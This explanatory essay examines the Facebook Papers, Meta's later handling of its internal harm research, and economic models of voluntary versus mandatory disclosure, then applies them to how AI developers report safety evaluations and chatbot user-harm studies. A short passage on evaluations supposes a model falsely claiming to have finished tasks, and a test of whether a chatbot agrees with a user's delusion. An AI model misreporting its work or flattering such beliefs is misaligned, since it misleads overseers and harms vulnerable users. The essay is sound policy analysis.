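# What the Facebook Papers imply for how AI developers disclose their internal safety findings

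## What did the Facebook Papers reveal about internal research?

The Facebook Papers are a large set of internal company documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave to US authorities and journalists in 2021. Many of them came from Facebook's own researchers, who had studied how its products affected users. The best-known part concerns the effects of Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app, on teenagers. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, while the documents were still in the news.

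Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) are now in a position similar to Facebook's. They test their models and study their users, and outsiders mostly see what the companies decide to release. Here, an *internal finding* means a result about a product's risks or harms that a company produced or commissioned and that outsiders cannot see unless someone releases it.

### The leak

Haugen worked on ranking and recommendation systems at Google, Pinterest and Yelp before joining Facebook in 2019. She told a Senate subcommittee that she first led product work on civic misinformation there and later moved to counter-espionage (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). Her evidence on teenagers came mainly from the documents and from what she had seen of how the company made decisions, because she was not one of the Instagram researchers.

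The material ran to tens of thousands of pages (Kelly and Duffy, *Facebook whistleblower testifies company ‘is operating in the shadows’*). It included research slide decks, posts and comments from Facebook's internal message board, and exchanges in which executives discussed how to present results to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents Haugen, filed disclosures with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (Hendrix, 2021, *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*). Haugen also gave documents to Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. Two groups of news organisations, one American and one European, later received copies of the SEC documents with the names of users and junior employees redacted (Fortune, 2021).

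The Facebook Papers contain the documents that one employee could access and chose to copy. They are good evidence that a particular study existed and of who saw it, but much weaker evidence of how typical that study was of Facebook's research.

### The Instagram studies

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) gave the first full account of the teen research. In 2019 and 2020, Facebook's researchers ran focus groups, online surveys and diary studies. In 2021, they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers to Facebook's data on how long respondents spent on Instagram and what they saw there. Over 18 months, the researchers gave five presentations on what they called a "teen mental health deep dive" and its follow-ups.

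Most of the famous numbers come from two slide decks, based on different samples, that circulated inside Facebook in the autumn of 2019. The company published both on 29 September 2021, adding critical notes to nearly every slide.

The October 2019 deck drew on qualitative sessions with 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain, and on a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teens. Facebook had recruited the 40 because they already struggled with body image, self-esteem, low mood or similar problems. Facebook noted that the survey went only to accounts with an up-to-date email address, so its respondents were not a random sample of teenage users.

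The November 2019 deck reported a survey of people aged 13 and over in six countries. Digital Wellbeing, a website that reproduced the slides, puts the total at 22,410 respondents. The survey asked each person about six "hard life moments", drawn at random from a list, and whether they had experienced each one in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else. People who said yes to at least one then got follow-up questions about a single experience, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact. The sample for any one experience was therefore much smaller than the total. By Facebook's count, fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the follow-up on body image.

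The line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls" came from that follow-up. The figure covers only girls who had already reported a body image problem in the past month, a condition the slide's headline left out. In *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, Facebook's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), reported that 22% of these girls said Instagram made them feel better about the problem and 45.5% said it made no difference. The remaining 32.5%, the "one in three", were fewer than 50 girls out of fewer than 150 respondents.

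The figures on suicidal thoughts need even more care. Wells and colleagues reported that among teens who had such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. These numbers come from the October deck, whose survey asked teens who reported a painful feeling whether it had started on the app. Facebook wrote in its note on the slide that the chart also left out teens who had experienced problems but traced none of them to Instagram, and estimated that this roughly doubled the percentages. Sixteen respondents said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. Facebook put this at about 1% of everyone surveyed, though 16 out of 2,605 is closer to 0.6%. More than 40% of teens who felt "unattractive" and about a quarter of those who felt "not good enough" said the feeling started on the app. These two widely repeated results appear to come from the same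 question and so to have the same narrow base.

A third well-known slide read "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression". The evidence for this came from sessions with the 40 recruited teenagers, not from a survey. The researchers described the reaction as unprompted, although the discussion guide included a direct question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

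The slide decks also contained favourable findings. On 11 of the 12 problems charted for teenage girls, more of those affected said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Among girls who had felt sad in the past month, 57% said Instagram made things better and 9% said it made things worse. Wells and colleagues reported that the researchers considered the effects of negative social comparison (judging oneself unfavourably against others) manageable for most teenagers.

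The studies found that a minority of teenagers said Instagram harmed them, especially their body image. They did not find that it harms teenagers in general. All the findings were based on self-reports, and Facebook stressed after the leak that they could not establish cause.

The researchers' own language was less cautious. In March 2020 they wrote that the pressure to look perfect, the habit of sharing only the best moments and an addictive product could together send teens towards eating disorders and depression. They also warned that Explore, the page of algorithmically chosen posts, could lead users deep into harmful content. One slide transcribed by the campaign group Fairplay reads: "Users' experience of a downward spiral is exacerbated by our platform." Raychoudhury said that staff used shorthand among colleagues who knew the limits of the work. That is a plausible explanation for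 a headline on a slide, but it explains less well why the researchers kept returning to the subject and proposing changes to the product.

### What Facebook told Congress

Zuckerberg was asked about children's mental health at the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Disinformation Nation* hearing on 25 March 2021, and said that research Facebook had seen showed that "using social apps to connect with other people can have positive mental health benefits". When asked whether the company had studied the effects on children, he said he believed it had. The following week, four House Republicans asked for any such studies, NDTV reported.

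The answer about benefits was defensible if taken literally, because it concerned using apps to connect with people, and many teenagers in Facebook's surveys had said that Instagram helped them. But it left out the unfavourable findings, which staff had already cited in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg himself. A member of Congress who heard the answer would have had no reason to suspect that Facebook's researchers had spent two years documenting problems.

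On 4 August 2021, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Zuckerberg to ask for Facebook's internal research. As Hendrix (2021) summarised it in *Document*, their request covered any link between the company's products and suicidal thoughts, anxiety, unhealthy patterns of use or negative self-image. Facebook replied on 17 August, according to a later letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal. The six-page reply included none of the studies. Facebook wrote that it knew of no expert consensus on how much screen time is too much, and that its internal research was proprietary and "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally".

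The *Journal* published its article on 14 September. Facebook gave Congress the two 2019 decks on 29 September, eight weeks after the senators' letter and one day before its head of safety, Antigone Davis, was due to testify. At Haugen's hearing on 5 October, Blumenthal complained that the company still would not say when it might decide whether to release more. His remarks are in the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).

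### Four steps at which a finding can be lost

A harmful effect can stay hidden for quite different reasons, and "the company knew and hid it" describes only some of them. There are four steps at which a finding can be lost:

1. Nobody seeks it.
2. It does not reach the people who make decisions.
3. Those people do not act on it.
4. The company does not disclose it.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rule that forces companies to publish their studies does nothing about a study that nobody commissioned.

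Facebook did look for problems among teenagers, paying staff for years to ask young users what was going wrong and testing at least one remedy. Haugen described a failure to look for problems elsewhere in the company. Her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and she told the senators that such understaffing quietly discouraged people from building better detection tools, which would have found more cases. Leaks are poor evidence about research that a company avoided, because employees cannot leak studies that were never done.

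Wells and colleagues reported that top executives reviewed the research. It was also cited in a presentation to Zuckerberg, which does not prove that he took in the detail but does show that the work went beyond the research team. Some Instagram researchers said they had trouble getting colleagues to recognise how serious the results were, and a former researcher remarked, "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses." Haugen testified that growth teams had little regular contact with the teams working on harms, and that new growth projects often undid the safety teams' work.

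Whether Facebook acted on the research is harder to judge. Take Project Daisy, a trial of hiding the count of "likes" on posts. Teenagers in focus groups had said the counts made them anxious, so Facebook ran a pilot without them and saw no movement in its measures of well-being. It offered the change to all users in May 2021 anyway, after senior executives argued that parents and the press would welcome it. In this case the company had a sensible hypothesis, a test and a clear result, and the result did not decide the matter. (Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, did acknowledge in public that the feature had changed little about how users felt.)

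In March 2021 the researchers also recommended showing users less celebrity content about fashion, beauty and relationships, and more content from close friends. One employee objected on the message board that celebrities with perfect lives were what Instagram was mostly about. Wells and colleagues report the objection but no decision to adopt the idea. Facebook credits its research with well-being guides, a dedicated way to report eating-disorder content and a control that limits sensitive posts in Explore. These changes are real, but they leave in place the features that most worried the researchers. "Partial failure" seems a fair description, though someone who thinks the surveys were too weak to justify redesigning the app would choose a milder one.

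Facebook plainly failed to be open with lawmakers and outside experts about its research. Lawmakers asked for it in March and again in August, but Facebook released it only after the press had it. In January 2020, a few months after the two decks circulated, Facebook invited the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt to its headquarters for a briefing on Instagram's efforts to reduce bullying and social pressure. Haidt later said that nobody there suggested the company had internal research showing a problem.

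Facebook had posted some work on social comparison on its public research site, and Mosseri told reporters in May 2021 that research he had seen suggested a "quite small" effect on teenagers' well-being. But when executives spoke in public, they often cited Oxford Internet Institute studies that found little correlation between social media and depression, and did not mention Facebook's own less favorable data. This comes close to *selective publication*, the practice of releasing some results and withholding others according to how they reflect on the company. The documents do not show whether anyone at Facebook chose on that basis or whether staff treated all product research as private, but the effect was the same for the senators who wrote in August.

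### The terms for AI companies

A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and converse on almost any subject. Laws on frontier AI define these developers by the amount of computation used to train a model and, for the heavier duties, also by the company's revenue. A firm that builds a companionship app on another company's model is therefore usually not a frontier developer, even if many teenagers use the app.

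A *model evaluation* is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it doesn't need to involve users. Researchers might ask a model several hundred questions about dangerous viruses and count the correct answers, or give it a task in a simulated office and check whether it lies about having finished. In *red-teaming*, a related practice, testers try to find a system's weaknesses by making it misbehave. Developers can do all this before release and repeat a test as often as they like.

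*User-harm research* is the study of how a product affects its users, through surveys, usage logs or experiments. The Instagram studies are an example. An AI company might survey people about loneliness and compare their answers with how many hours they spend talking to a chatbot, or randomly assign volunteers to different versions of the chatbot and follow them for a month. One possible harm to study is *emotional reliance*, an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Much of this research can only happen once the product has users, because the effects may build up over months of ordinary use.

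A *system card* is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. Some run to hundreds of pages. System cards are the closest thing the AI industry has to routine publication of internal findings, and Facebook's product research in 2021 had no comparable outlet. The developer decides what goes into the card, so a reader cannot tell from the card alone which results are missing. The cards consist mostly of model evaluations, and research on harm to users has no equally regular outlet.

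## Why might a company hide findings or avoid making them?

Facebook's researchers looked for harm to teenagers and found some, and in September 2021 their work became the main evidence against the company. A company in that position can change its product, guard its research more closely, or do less research. Economists have a fairly simple account of when the last two options benefit a company, and Meta's conduct after the leak is an unusually well documented case to compare with it.

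### Meta's research after the leak

On 15 September 2021, the day after the *Wall Street Journal* published its article on Instagram and teenage girls, Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that recent events had made him "consider whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". The email became public in early 2026 through a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. The Verge reported on the exchange, and Digitpatrox reposted the article as *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*.

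Zuckerberg complained that companies that did less research attracted less criticism. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well" for it. He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding such research, while Twitter and Snap might lack the resources for it. Facebook reported more child sexual abuse material than its peers, and he believed people took this to mean that Facebook had more of it.

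At least two executives replied that the research should continue. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to areas where the problem clearly correlated with use of the products. David Ginsberg, another vice-president, said the company needed the work to make a good product, whatever it did for society. A few days later Guy Rosen, who led platform safety, circulated several options. One was to centralise the teams that studied sensitive topics, which would give the company more control over who saw their work. The most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when needed.

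The executives recommended centralising. Mosseri was about to testify in Congress. He objected to announcing the change after his testimony because he thought it would leak and "make it look like I was hiding something". Meta announced it before he testified.

The headline of 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* overstates what Zuckerberg wrote. He asked whether Meta should change its approach and noted that a rival did well without such studies, but he also wrote that people should commend Meta for doing them. The executives chose an option that mainly concerned access. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told The Verge that the company was proud of its "transparent, industry-leading research" and had used it to design features such as teen accounts.

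Zuckerberg publicly defended the research programme that autumn. After Haugen's testimony he wrote a note to staff, circulated as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, asking why Facebook would have created an "industry-leading research program" if it wanted to ignore research. Later in October he told financial analysts that the company had an "open culture" that encouraged research, Fortune reported. His question to staff was reasonable, and the economists' answer to it does not depend on whether he was sincere.

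Matt Perault, who had left Facebook's public policy team in 2019, wrote in ProMarket that it was "almost inevitable" that the company would respond to the leak by studying fewer controversial topics and showing the results to fewer people. Haugen had been shocked that more than 60,000 employees could open the documents she copied, and Perault thought companies across the industry would now restrict access to those who needed it. He also expected them to avoid hiring prominent critics. These were predictions, and Perault disclosed that Facebook helped fund his research centre. His argument is still useful because it starts from what executives would learn from the leak, as Zuckerberg's email does.

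Some of the reluctance was already present in the autumn of 2018, when employees proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endlessly scrolling feeds. Duffy's *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show* describes court documents in which they expressed doubts about involving Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist, because they feared he might suggest changes that the product teams would refuse to make. Planning notes also listed a loss of engagement (time and activity on the site) as a possible downside.

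Facebook never carried out the audit. Its spokesperson said that other research on the subject had informed later changes, including parental controls. In May 2019 the company published a survey of 20,000 users on nearly the same subject, which found "problematic use" among about 3% of its US users and a higher rate among teenagers and young adults. Facebook may have dropped the audit because it feared an awkward answer, but an audit with outside experts would also have been harder to run than a survey.

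### The virtual-reality testimony

On 9 September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Both had worked on safety in virtual reality (VR), where people wearing headsets move through a simulated space as animated figures, often among strangers. Sattizahn was one of six current and former employees who had supported their disclosure with sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

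Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, said that Meta responded to Haugen by tightening its control over research. He said it told researchers how to write reports to limit the company's risk and restricted access to the internal groups where teams had shared data. Anyone working on a sensitive subject had to send plans, data and drafts to an assigned lawyer. He alleged that Meta banned certain topics and survey questions, stopped ongoing studies, softened findings and had recordings and notes destroyed. He also said it had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that the company could claim not to know about them.

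Sattizahn's own VR studies, which he began in 2022, found that about 44% of users reported a harm within the previous three weeks. That figure counts rudeness, which 39% of users reported, but 14% reported physical sexual advances. Women were more likely than men to report verbal sexual advances (23% against 9%) and to say that harm in VR had caused them anxiety or stress (47% against 23%). Sattizahn did not tell the senators how many people had answered, and the answers, like those in the Instagram surveys, were self-reports.

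Sattizahn said Meta then removed the questions about emotional and psychological harm from his research because it considered the answers too "risky" to know. In later written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalled objecting to the company lawyer who gave the order. By his account, she replied, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." If he is right, Meta already had one troubling result and removed the questions to avoid getting another.

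Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, described similar restrictions on research about children. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014 but had no researcher dedicated to whether its VR software was safe for children until Savage took up that work in 2022. A lawyer told her what she could and could not study, and she was instructed not to investigate the kinds of harm children experienced. She could not tell the senators what share of children came to harm, because Meta "would not allow me to conduct this research". Scrutiny of the research kept increasing, and she doubted that she could have published her early 2022 reports a year later.

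Savage also said that children below the minimum age were common in Meta's virtual worlds, and that if the company acknowledged them, children's privacy law would require it to remove them. Meta would then lose users and have to report lower engagement to shareholders. In 2023 Meta said it had no record of large numbers of underage users, and Savage said this was because it had purposely avoided collecting the data.

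The most disputed episode is an interview in Germany in which, according to Sattizahn, a teenage boy said that strangers had sexually propositioned him and a younger child in VR (PBS, 2025, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation). Sattizahn said that his supervisor ordered the recording deleted and that the final report omitted the allegations.

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that these claims were "nonsense" based on selectively leaked documents. The spokesperson said Meta had never had a blanket prohibition on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its VR division on issues including youth safety and well-being. As for deleting data, Meta said privacy rules require a company to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verifiable consent. It also disputed that lawyers could approve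 or reject projects, and said they never edited results.

Sattizahn replied that nobody had alleged a blanket ban and that he and the other whistleblowers had carried out many of the 180 studies themselves. He said that in the German case the team had not interviewed the younger child or collected identifying details, and that the mother had consented.

The number of studies, 180, does not settle much, because a company can approve many studies and still keep particular questions out of them. Privacy law could explain deleting a recording, but it is harder to see how it would require leaving an anonymous account out of a written report. The two sides contradict each other on whether lawyers edited findings. Savage's and Sattizahn's accounts agree, but both come from the VR division, so they are weaker evidence about the rest of Meta.

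### What lawyers told the teen researchers

Court records give some support from outside that division. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During the exchange of evidence, Meta handed over four internal documents, then tried to take them back by claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps clients' exchanges with lawyers confidential when they seek legal advice. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected that claim on 23 October 2025. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* gives her reasons.

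The documents date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. They contain conversations in which researchers passed on what lawyers had told them. In two of them, by Williams's account, lawyers advised removing parts of the research that showed Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth was about a presentation to executives on the harmful content that teenagers saw. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove", "block" and "limit".

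Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, under which the privilege lapses if a client uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The District only had to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe this had happened. In a footnote, she wrote that she had not decided whether Meta acted on the advice to commit any wrongdoing. She also rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up the privilege through its public statements, including a 2021 interview in which its head of global affairs denied that the company commissions research and then hides it.

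Meta disagreed with the ruling. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), a spokesperson called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings. In January 2026 the judge refused to reconsider. She said Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages, according to Curley's *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (2026).

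That same month, two California courts handling related lawsuits considered the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. Field (2026) reported the federal decision in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, and the lawyer Michael Berman (2026) later went through its reasoning in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*. The federal court agreed that advice to destroy evidence would lose its protection, but found that nobody had destroyed any here, because versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. Two of the documents concerned a proposed change to the plan for a study called MYST, but the researchers did not make that change. Nobody seriously disputed that the slides for the executives had changed. The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions, and warned that a basic premise of its reasoning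 would be false if they did not exist.

The California state court went further in Meta's favour, holding that the privilege covers advice on "the direction of a client's future research activities", on how to describe findings and on whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, quoted that ruling in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which asked an appeals court to overturn Williams's orders. The groups argued that companies need lawyers to catch careless wording, such as one employee's speculation presented as the company's conclusion. They have a point, since any competent reviewer, lawyer or not, would have corrected the headline on Instagram's "one in three teen girls" slide.

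On 16 July 2026 the appeals court left Williams's orders in place. It could have intervened only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also reported that the court found no "clear and indisputable error", which does not mean the court agreed with her.

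The judges differed on whether the messages could stay confidential. Meta did not dispute their accuracy before Williams, so it is reasonably safe to conclude that lawyers advised on the content of teen research with liability in mind. It is less clear how often they did so and how much research changed as a result. If the California state court is right, a lawyer may confidentially advise a company not to run a study because of what it might find, but destroying the results of a completed study can forfeit the privilege and bring penalties.

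### When silence pays

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, usually by asking what buyers should conclude when a seller says nothing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth 100, 60 or 20 to buyers, and a test reveals which. The seller can withhold the result but cannot lie about it, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth.

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that if everyone knows a firm has a result, outsiders can learn what it is even without a disclosure law. Suppose the result is equally likely to show that a product is worth 100, 60 or 20. If outsiders treated silence as neutral, they would pay the average, 60, so a firm that had found 100 would publish. Silence would then mean either 60 or 20, and outsiders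 would pay 40, so a firm that had found 60 would publish as well. Only a firm that had found 20 would have any reason to stay quiet, so outsiders would take silence to mean 20. Economists call this *unravelling*.

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the assumption that outsiders know whether a firm has a result. Suppose they think it 50% likely that a firm has tested its product. Out of six such firms, three have not tested, and the other three have found that their products are worth 100, 60 and 20. The two with the better results publish them. The four silent firms are the three untested ones, whose products are worth 60 each on average, and the one that found 20. Their products are worth 200 in total, so outsiders pay 50 for each. The firm that found 20 gains 30 by staying silent, because outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm that never tested.

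This protection shrinks as outsiders become more confident that a result exists. If they think it 90% likely that a firm has tested, then out of 30 firms they expect three to be untested and nine to be hiding a result of 20. These 12 silent firms are worth 30 on average, so a firm gains only 10 by hiding a bad result. At 100% it gains nothing, because outsiders can infer that any silent firm has found 20.

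A company can therefore benefit from hiding that a study exists, as well as what it found. The members of Congress who asked about children's mental health in 2021 did not know which studies Facebook had. For AI developers, this problem is likely to be worse with research on user harm than with model evaluations. If a new system card leaves out a familiar safety test, readers can notice by comparing it with earlier cards and ask why. But if a company has published nothing on whether its chatbot makes people lonelier, they cannot tell whether it found something bad or never checked.

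Dye's model also provides an answer to Zuckerberg's question about why a company that wanted to ignore research would build a research programme. In the earlier case, where outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a firm has tested, a firm that has not tested sells for 50. A firm that tests sells for 100, 60 or, if it hides the worst result, 50, which averages 70. It is therefore worth spending up to 20 on the test, even for a firm that intends to hide a bad result. This doesn't show why Facebook built its programme, but it does mean that having a programme is poor evidence that a company is open about the results.

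Outsiders pay an average of 60 per product across the six firms, which equals the products' average value. The firm with the bad result gains its extra 30 at the expense of the three untested firms. Each untested firm's product sells for 10 less than its average value because the firm cannot prove that it isn't hiding a bad result.

### When knowing becomes costly

Requiring firms to disclose every test, the obvious remedy for hidden findings, also reduces their incentive to test. Steven Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012) examine this effect. A firm that may stay silent can benefit from good results while avoiding part of the loss from bad ones, and a duty to disclose removes that advantage.

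Suppose, in the example, that the law requires firms to disclose every test and that they obey. Outsiders then know that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they pay the full average of 60 for it. A firm that tests will sell for 100, 60 or 20, depending on the result, which also averages 60. Testing doesn't raise the expected price, so a firm won't test if doing so costs anything.

A company has more reason to avoid testing if knowing about a problem carries its own penalty. Lawsuits may depend on what the company knew, or a bad result may create an expensive duty, as Savage said it would with underage users. If that penalty is 30, a company that tests ends up with 100, 60 or minus 10, an average of 50, while one that never tests still gets 60.

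| Rule | Untested firm receives | Tested firm receives, on average | Gain from testing, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure optional; outsiders think a test 50% likely | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Disclosure optional; outsiders think a test 90% likely | 30 | about 63 | about 33 |
| Every test disclosed | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Every test disclosed, with a penalty of 30 for knowing of a bad result | 60 | 50 | −10 |

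When outsiders expect testing, the reward for it increases because an untested firm's silence looks worse. The penalty alone doesn't deter testing in this example either. With optional disclosure and outsiders at 50%, a penalty of 30 lowers the tested firm's average from 70 to 60, which is still above 50. Testing leaves the firm worse off when it faces the penalty and can no longer hide its findings.

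Leaks push a company towards that position. An employer that expects its staff to leak bad results faces something like a disclosure rule, though an erratic one, with scandal as the penalty. In his remark about Apple, Zuckerberg was in effect noticing that the firm with 60 was doing better than the firm with 50. Of the options Rosen circulated, restricting access to sensitive research makes leaks less likely, so the company again gains something by staying silent, while disbanding the teams means it no longer learns the results at all. Meta mostly chose to restrict access, if the emails are a fair guide, and by Savage's and Sattizahn's accounts it later did some of both.

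Polinsky and Shavell accept that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once the firm has the information, but they worry that firms may gather less of it. Either effect can be larger, so this is not a general case against mandatory disclosure. They also found that the problem depends on liability. A firm that must pay for all the harm its product causes, whatever it knew, gains nothing by hiding a risk from its customers. The incentive to stay ignorant is strongest where the law punishes a company for what it knew but does little to hold it responsible for what it could have found out.

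### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is probably that tests help companies improve their products, which was Ginsberg's argument for keeping the research at Meta. Suppose a firm that finds its product is worth 20 can spend 10 on repairs and raise the value to 60. Under compulsory disclosure, testing then yields 100, 60 or, after paying for repairs, 50. The average is 70, compared with 60 for not testing. The penalty of 30 would wipe out this advantage if it applied even to firms that made the repair, so it matters a good deal whether a company that finds and fixes a problem ends up worse off than one that never looked.

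The example also understates the penalties a firm can face for never testing. Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible for failing to check an obvious danger. Drug companies, for instance, cannot sell a new medicine without first testing it for side effects. In the last row of the table, a firm that expected to pay more than 10 for not testing would do better to test.

Employees' motives can differ from the company's. Sattizahn said he objected repeatedly when lawyers altered his work. Some employees will investigate a harm because they think it is right, and a few will go public if their employer buries the result. That makes concealment riskier, but it can also make companies more careful about whom they hire and what they let employees study. Perault expected companies to prefer people who like to work for change from within.

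Concern for reputation can encourage openness or discourage it. The firm in the example sells once, but a real company has to be believed again next year, and outsiders who catch it hiding a bad result will assume worse when it is silent later. That is a reason to be open. In Zuckerberg's experience, though, openness also hurt the company, since he believed the media would use any research to argue that Meta was doing too little. In the example, this would mean that outsiders misread results. If they treated a published 60 as a 40, a firm with a middling result would also prefer to stay silent and sell for about 50, and the public would see only the best results.

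Finally, the outsiders who set the price in the example also bear the harm. At Instagram, advertisers pay for the service but mostly don't bear the harm. A teenager's distress costs the company money only if it drives away users or advertisers, or brings in regulators or courts. Even if everyone knows that a study exists, the company may lose little by staying silent about it when the people paying have no particular reason to ask.

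## How do AI safety evaluations differ from research on social media harm?

In the Instagram studies, Facebook asked teenagers how the product made them feel. Most of the safety testing that AI developers publish involves no users, so the comparison with Facebook fits some of these developers' internal findings much better than others.

| | Instagram's teen research | Model evaluations | Research on chatbot users |
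|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Teenagers | A model | People who use the chatbot |
| Timing | After release | Mostly before release | Mostly after release |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Surveys yes, work with Facebook's usage data no | Yes, once the model is on sale | Surveys and trials yes, work with conversation logs no |
| Evidence of cause | Self-reports and a few product trials | Repeated runs with one thing changed | Surveys, logs and randomised trials |
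| Danger in publishing details | Little beyond privacy | Sometimes serious | Little beyond privacy |
| Publication norm | Confidential | A system card with each major model | No regular outlet |
| Commercial effect of a bad result | Harmful | Helpful or harmful, depending on the finding | Harmful |

### Testing a model and studying people

A developer can give a model the same task a thousand times, then change one sentence in the instructions and repeat all the runs. Suppose the model falsely claims to have finished a job in 30 out of 100 runs when the instructions mention a deadline, and in only 5 out of 100 when they don't. The deadline very probably accounts for most of the difference, because nothing else changed.

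People are harder to study than AI models. If heavy users of a chatbot are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to it for company. A developer can help distinguish these explanations by randomly giving users different versions of the product, much as Facebook tested hiding the count of "likes". But it can't ethically give vulnerable people a version that it expects to harm them, and trials are bad at catching rare harms. If heavy use made one person in 10,000 delusional, a trial with 1,000 volunteers would most likely contain no such case. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the same rate, more than 120,000 of them would become delusional.

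Model evaluations give clean evidence only about the model's behaviour. Whether a model that knows a lot about viruses would help a real attacker also depends on the attacker. Researchers can investigate this with an *uplift study*, in which some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and others with only the internet. An uplift study is an experiment on people, so it has the usual problems of cost and sample size.

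Some research on user harm can also start with testing the model. A tester can play a user who believes that strangers are following him and record whether the chatbot agrees. Instagram could do less of this kind of testing because other users wrote most of the posts that upset teenagers, whereas a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Scripted conversations still can't show how many real users have such exchanges or what happens to those users afterwards.

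### Who can check the results

Once a model is on sale, universities, journalists and competitors can test it themselves. A company gains little by hiding a bad result if outsiders can soon get the same result. But outsiders normally get the model with its safeguards switched on, while the developer can also test it without them. Companies also update their models, so an outsider who repeats a test may be testing a slightly different model. Outsiders cannot test unreleased models at all.

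Outside researchers can't see a chatbot's conversation logs, even after the model is released. They can survey users or pay volunteers to share their chats, but they can't count how many people discussed suicide with a chatbot last week or see whether conversations grew longer after an update. Outsiders had the same difficulty with Instagram, because only Facebook held the usage data.

Privacy is a good reason to keep the logs themselves closed. It is a much weaker reason to withhold totals that identify nobody.

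Facebook's researchers mostly had to ask people about their troubles, but chatbot users often describe theirs in detail, and the logs also record the chatbot's replies. A developer that never looked for distress in those conversations would therefore find it harder than Facebook to argue that it had no way of knowing about it. But the logs end when the user closes the app, so they are much better evidence of what the chatbot said than of what the user did next.

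### When publication is dangerous

An AI developer sometimes has reason to withhold safety findings because they could help someone cause harm. When Facebook kept its research from senators in August 2021, it did not claim that the slides could help someone hurt teenagers.

If testers find that a model can correct a mistake in a procedure for growing a dangerous virus, publishing the test score warns the public, but publishing the transcript would give everyone the correction. Publishing an unrepaired flaw in widely used software, or the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards, creates a similar problem. Publishing the test questions can also ruin the test, because developers train later models on text from the internet and those models may learn the answers.

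These are reasons to withhold details, but they don't usually justify hiding that a test took place, who ran it or roughly how the model did. The boundary can be hard to draw, since even a short summary may reveal to an attacker which part of a project the model is good at. The developer decides what is too dangerous to publish, but it may also be embarrassed by the result, particularly if its own safeguard failed. Confidential disclosure to a government body or a vetted outside tester would solve some of these problems.

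Studies of users rarely raise the same difficulty. Researchers would have to remove names, and perhaps any self-harm methods described in transcripts, but they could still publish the share of heavy users who showed signs of emotional reliance.

### Why danger can sell and dependence cannot

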